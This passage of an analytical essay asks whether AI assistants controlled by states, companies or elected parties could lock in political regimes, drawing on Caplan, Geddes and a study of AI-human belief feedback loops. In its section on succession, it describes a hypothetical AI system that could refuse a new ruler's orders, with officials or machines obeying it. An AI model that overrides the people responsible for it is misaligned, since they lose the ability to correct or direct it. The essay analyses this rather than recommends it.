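Foreign and modified models make it harder for a regime to control every source of information. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Pan pointed out that people can retrain such a model to remove some of its political restrictions. Margaret Roberts suggested that citizens could then use AI for work that used to require an organisation, such as searching millions of government documents for evidence of corruption. A regime could stop its developers from publishing weights, but it would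 also have to keep out copies from abroad and find those already on people's computers.

Access to better models also creates a new version of Caplan's dilemma. China's exemption for models that are not offered to the public helps the country keep up with its rivals, but it may expose scientists and managers to answers that ordinary citizens cannot get. Some of these people will become senior officials, and Caplan thinks the Soviet Union changed because its senior officials lost faith. If censored models remain about as good as uncensored ones at technical work, the regime could give its elite censored models without losing much technical capability, though officials would still travel abroad and see how people live there.

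### Training the next model

An assistant's answers can affect later models, because developers train those models on text and feedback from people who have used earlier ones. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied whether this loop could make a population permanently certain of something false.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps measuring it, with random errors, and tells the AI what they believe and how confident they are. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result. Each person then adds the report to their own evidence as if it were independent, although it already includes what they told the AI. They therefore count their earlier beliefs twice, give the AI a more confident answer, and count that answer again in the next round.

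Suppose the AI weights each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's confidence by λ₂. If each of the N − 1 people begins with one unit of confidence, the AI receives (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each person gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is less than 1, the returned confidence shrinks every round, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the right answer. If it is more than 1, the returned confidence grows every round, while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount of evidence. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and people become ever more certain of a wrong answer. With one AI and 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1.

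The result is less alarming than it first appears, because an answer counts as wrong in the model even if it is only slightly off. The random errors of 100 people largely cancel out, so the group would usually settle near the truth, and a larger group would settle even closer.

The low threshold also depends on the AI's trust in each person staying the same as the group grows, and Qiu and colleagues point out that it usually falls. If the AI gave all of its users together the same weight as one fully trusted person, λ₁ would be 1 ÷ (N − 1), and the echo would grow only if λ₂ were above 1, meaning that people trusted the AI more than their own evidence.

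The model does not include a government, and this omission matters even more when it is applied to a regime. The loop strengthens whatever users believed at the start, so if they despised their rulers, it would entrench their contempt. To entrench loyalty, the state would have to keep users' opinions out of the training data or outweigh them with its own material.

Audits suggest that state-coordinated media already influence foreign models, so a state can probably give a model a political lean. Nobody has tracked whether a doctrine survives through several generations of models. Training on too much AI-generated text can also make models worse, a problem known as model collapse.

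Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model. Each copy played a person with an opinion taken from an online debate forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and presented the summary as expert knowledge. On all four subjects, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and had them consult it in every round, whereas real people also talk to friends and notice when prices rise.

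Finally, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, mainly those about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates, as would happen if the loop were operating. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

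Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for factors such as date and language. All six estimates suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call their evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. People may have begun to use the new versions for different tasks. A narrower range of subjects doesn't show that anyone's political beliefs changed, let alone became permanent.

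### What citizens believe about each other

A state-controlled assistant could also help a regime survive without making anyone like it. In the coordination models, it would only have to keep people who dislike the government from learning how many others do. This is probably the most plausible way for an assistant to prolong a regime, because it does not require a lasting change in political opinions. Chinese models refuse requests to organise people, which fits this aim. But nobody has tested whether using such an assistant for months changes what people believe about their neighbours' political views, so the effect on a regime's survival is still conjecture.

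The regime would also have to keep people from coordinating in every crisis. Suppose a serious crisis occurs once a decade, and the assistant has a 90 percent chance of preventing an uprising each time. The regime's chance of surviving ten crises is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The assistant would have to succeed about 99 percent of the time to give the regime a 90 percent chance of lasting the century.

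Hiding discontent from the public may hide it from the ruler too. Caplan argues that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to pass on bad news, and that this contributed to errors such as Stalin's refusal to believe that Hitler was about to invade. If officials use the national assistant to write their reports, the ruler may end up reading its reassuring account of public opinion.

Hidden discontent also makes it very difficult for outsiders to confirm that a regime is locked in. Even if researchers could ignore that discontent, to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk of breakdown was below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 years of data without a breakdown, such as 30 similar regimes observed for a century each.

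### Surviving a change of leader

Many autocracies survive the loss of a leader. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes brought down the regime. An assistant could make succession safer by telling the whole country at once who the new leader is and why the rules entitle him to govern. Rivals would then have less time to test their support. But they might fight for control of the operator, as coup plotters have often fought for the radio station, and use the assistant to announce a different leader.

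Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because the main threat came from sceptics inside the party, who hid their doubts until they had power, rather than from ordinary citizens. He imagined that brain scans might one day expose these sceptics. An assistant could be a cruder substitute if officials used it for years to write speeches and think through problems. Such records might have revealed a reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev before his colleagues chose him to lead the Soviet Union. But ambitious officials would soon learn to hide their doubts from the assistant, and the people who read the records could use them to ruin loyal rivals.

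Preserving the doctrine itself would be harder. An exact copy of a model would preserve it only if nobody retrained or replaced the copy. If Nikita Khrushchev had inherited an assistant that praised Stalin, he could have had it retrained before he denounced Stalin's crimes.

To bind his successor, a ruler would need a system that could refuse the successor's orders, and officials or machines that would obey the system instead. Such a system might also be able to refuse the ruler who built it, so most dictators would probably see it as a dangerous rival. A dying ruler might accept that risk, or competing factions might agree to it because they trusted the system more than each other. This could lead to the kind of institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, but it would require giving AI real power rather than just making a chatbot more persuasive.

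A regime's need for human supporters is another obstacle to permanence. As long as people command the army and run the ministries, they can stage a coup or agree to change the rules, whatever doctrine the assistant teaches. AI that replaced those people would remove this risk by carrying out orders, not by convincing citizens that the regime had a right to rule.

### When a company or an elected government has control

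A company that runs a popular assistant could influence politics for longer than any one government, because voters who can remove a president have no vote on who writes the assistant's system prompt. But the company cannot rule a country the way a regime does, since it has no army and cannot imprison its critics.

A company could also give people in many countries answers with the same slant. Caplan valued having different societies because they let people see that other ways of living were possible. If one assistant became the main source of information everywhere, those societies would still exist, but people would learn about all of them from the same company. This would be less extreme than a world government, since people could still travel and read, and governments could still regulate the company.

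Competition provides some protection from a company with a political agenda. Users who dislike one assistant's answers can choose another, and a company with customers in every party has a commercial reason not to offend half of them. These protections are weaker if people cannot easily move their records to another assistant, or if rival companies train their models on the same text and the models learn the same political bias. A company might also adopt a government's position to keep a licence or a contract, which would give the state influence over an assistant it does not own.

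An elected government could use an assistant to win votes, but a small advantage would not keep it in office for long. Suppose a ruling party needs more than half the vote to win, and its share varies around 50 percent from election to election, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If an assistant added 1 percentage point, the party's chance of winning each election would rise from 50 to about 58 percent. Its chance of winning ten in a row would rise only from 0.1 to 0.4 percent.

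The danger is greater if the party uses one victory to make later elections unfair. Geddes and colleagues date the start of some autocracies to when an elected government limited competition, for example by arresting opposition politicians. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features were more likely to break down than full democracies or full autocracies. In such a country, an assistant might do more damage by convincing people that postponing an election is lawful than by persuading them to vote for the government.

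A party that expects to lose office one day has a reason to oppose political control of assistants and to support independent audits and public system prompts, because its opponents would inherit that control. It has less reason to do either once it no longer expects to lose.
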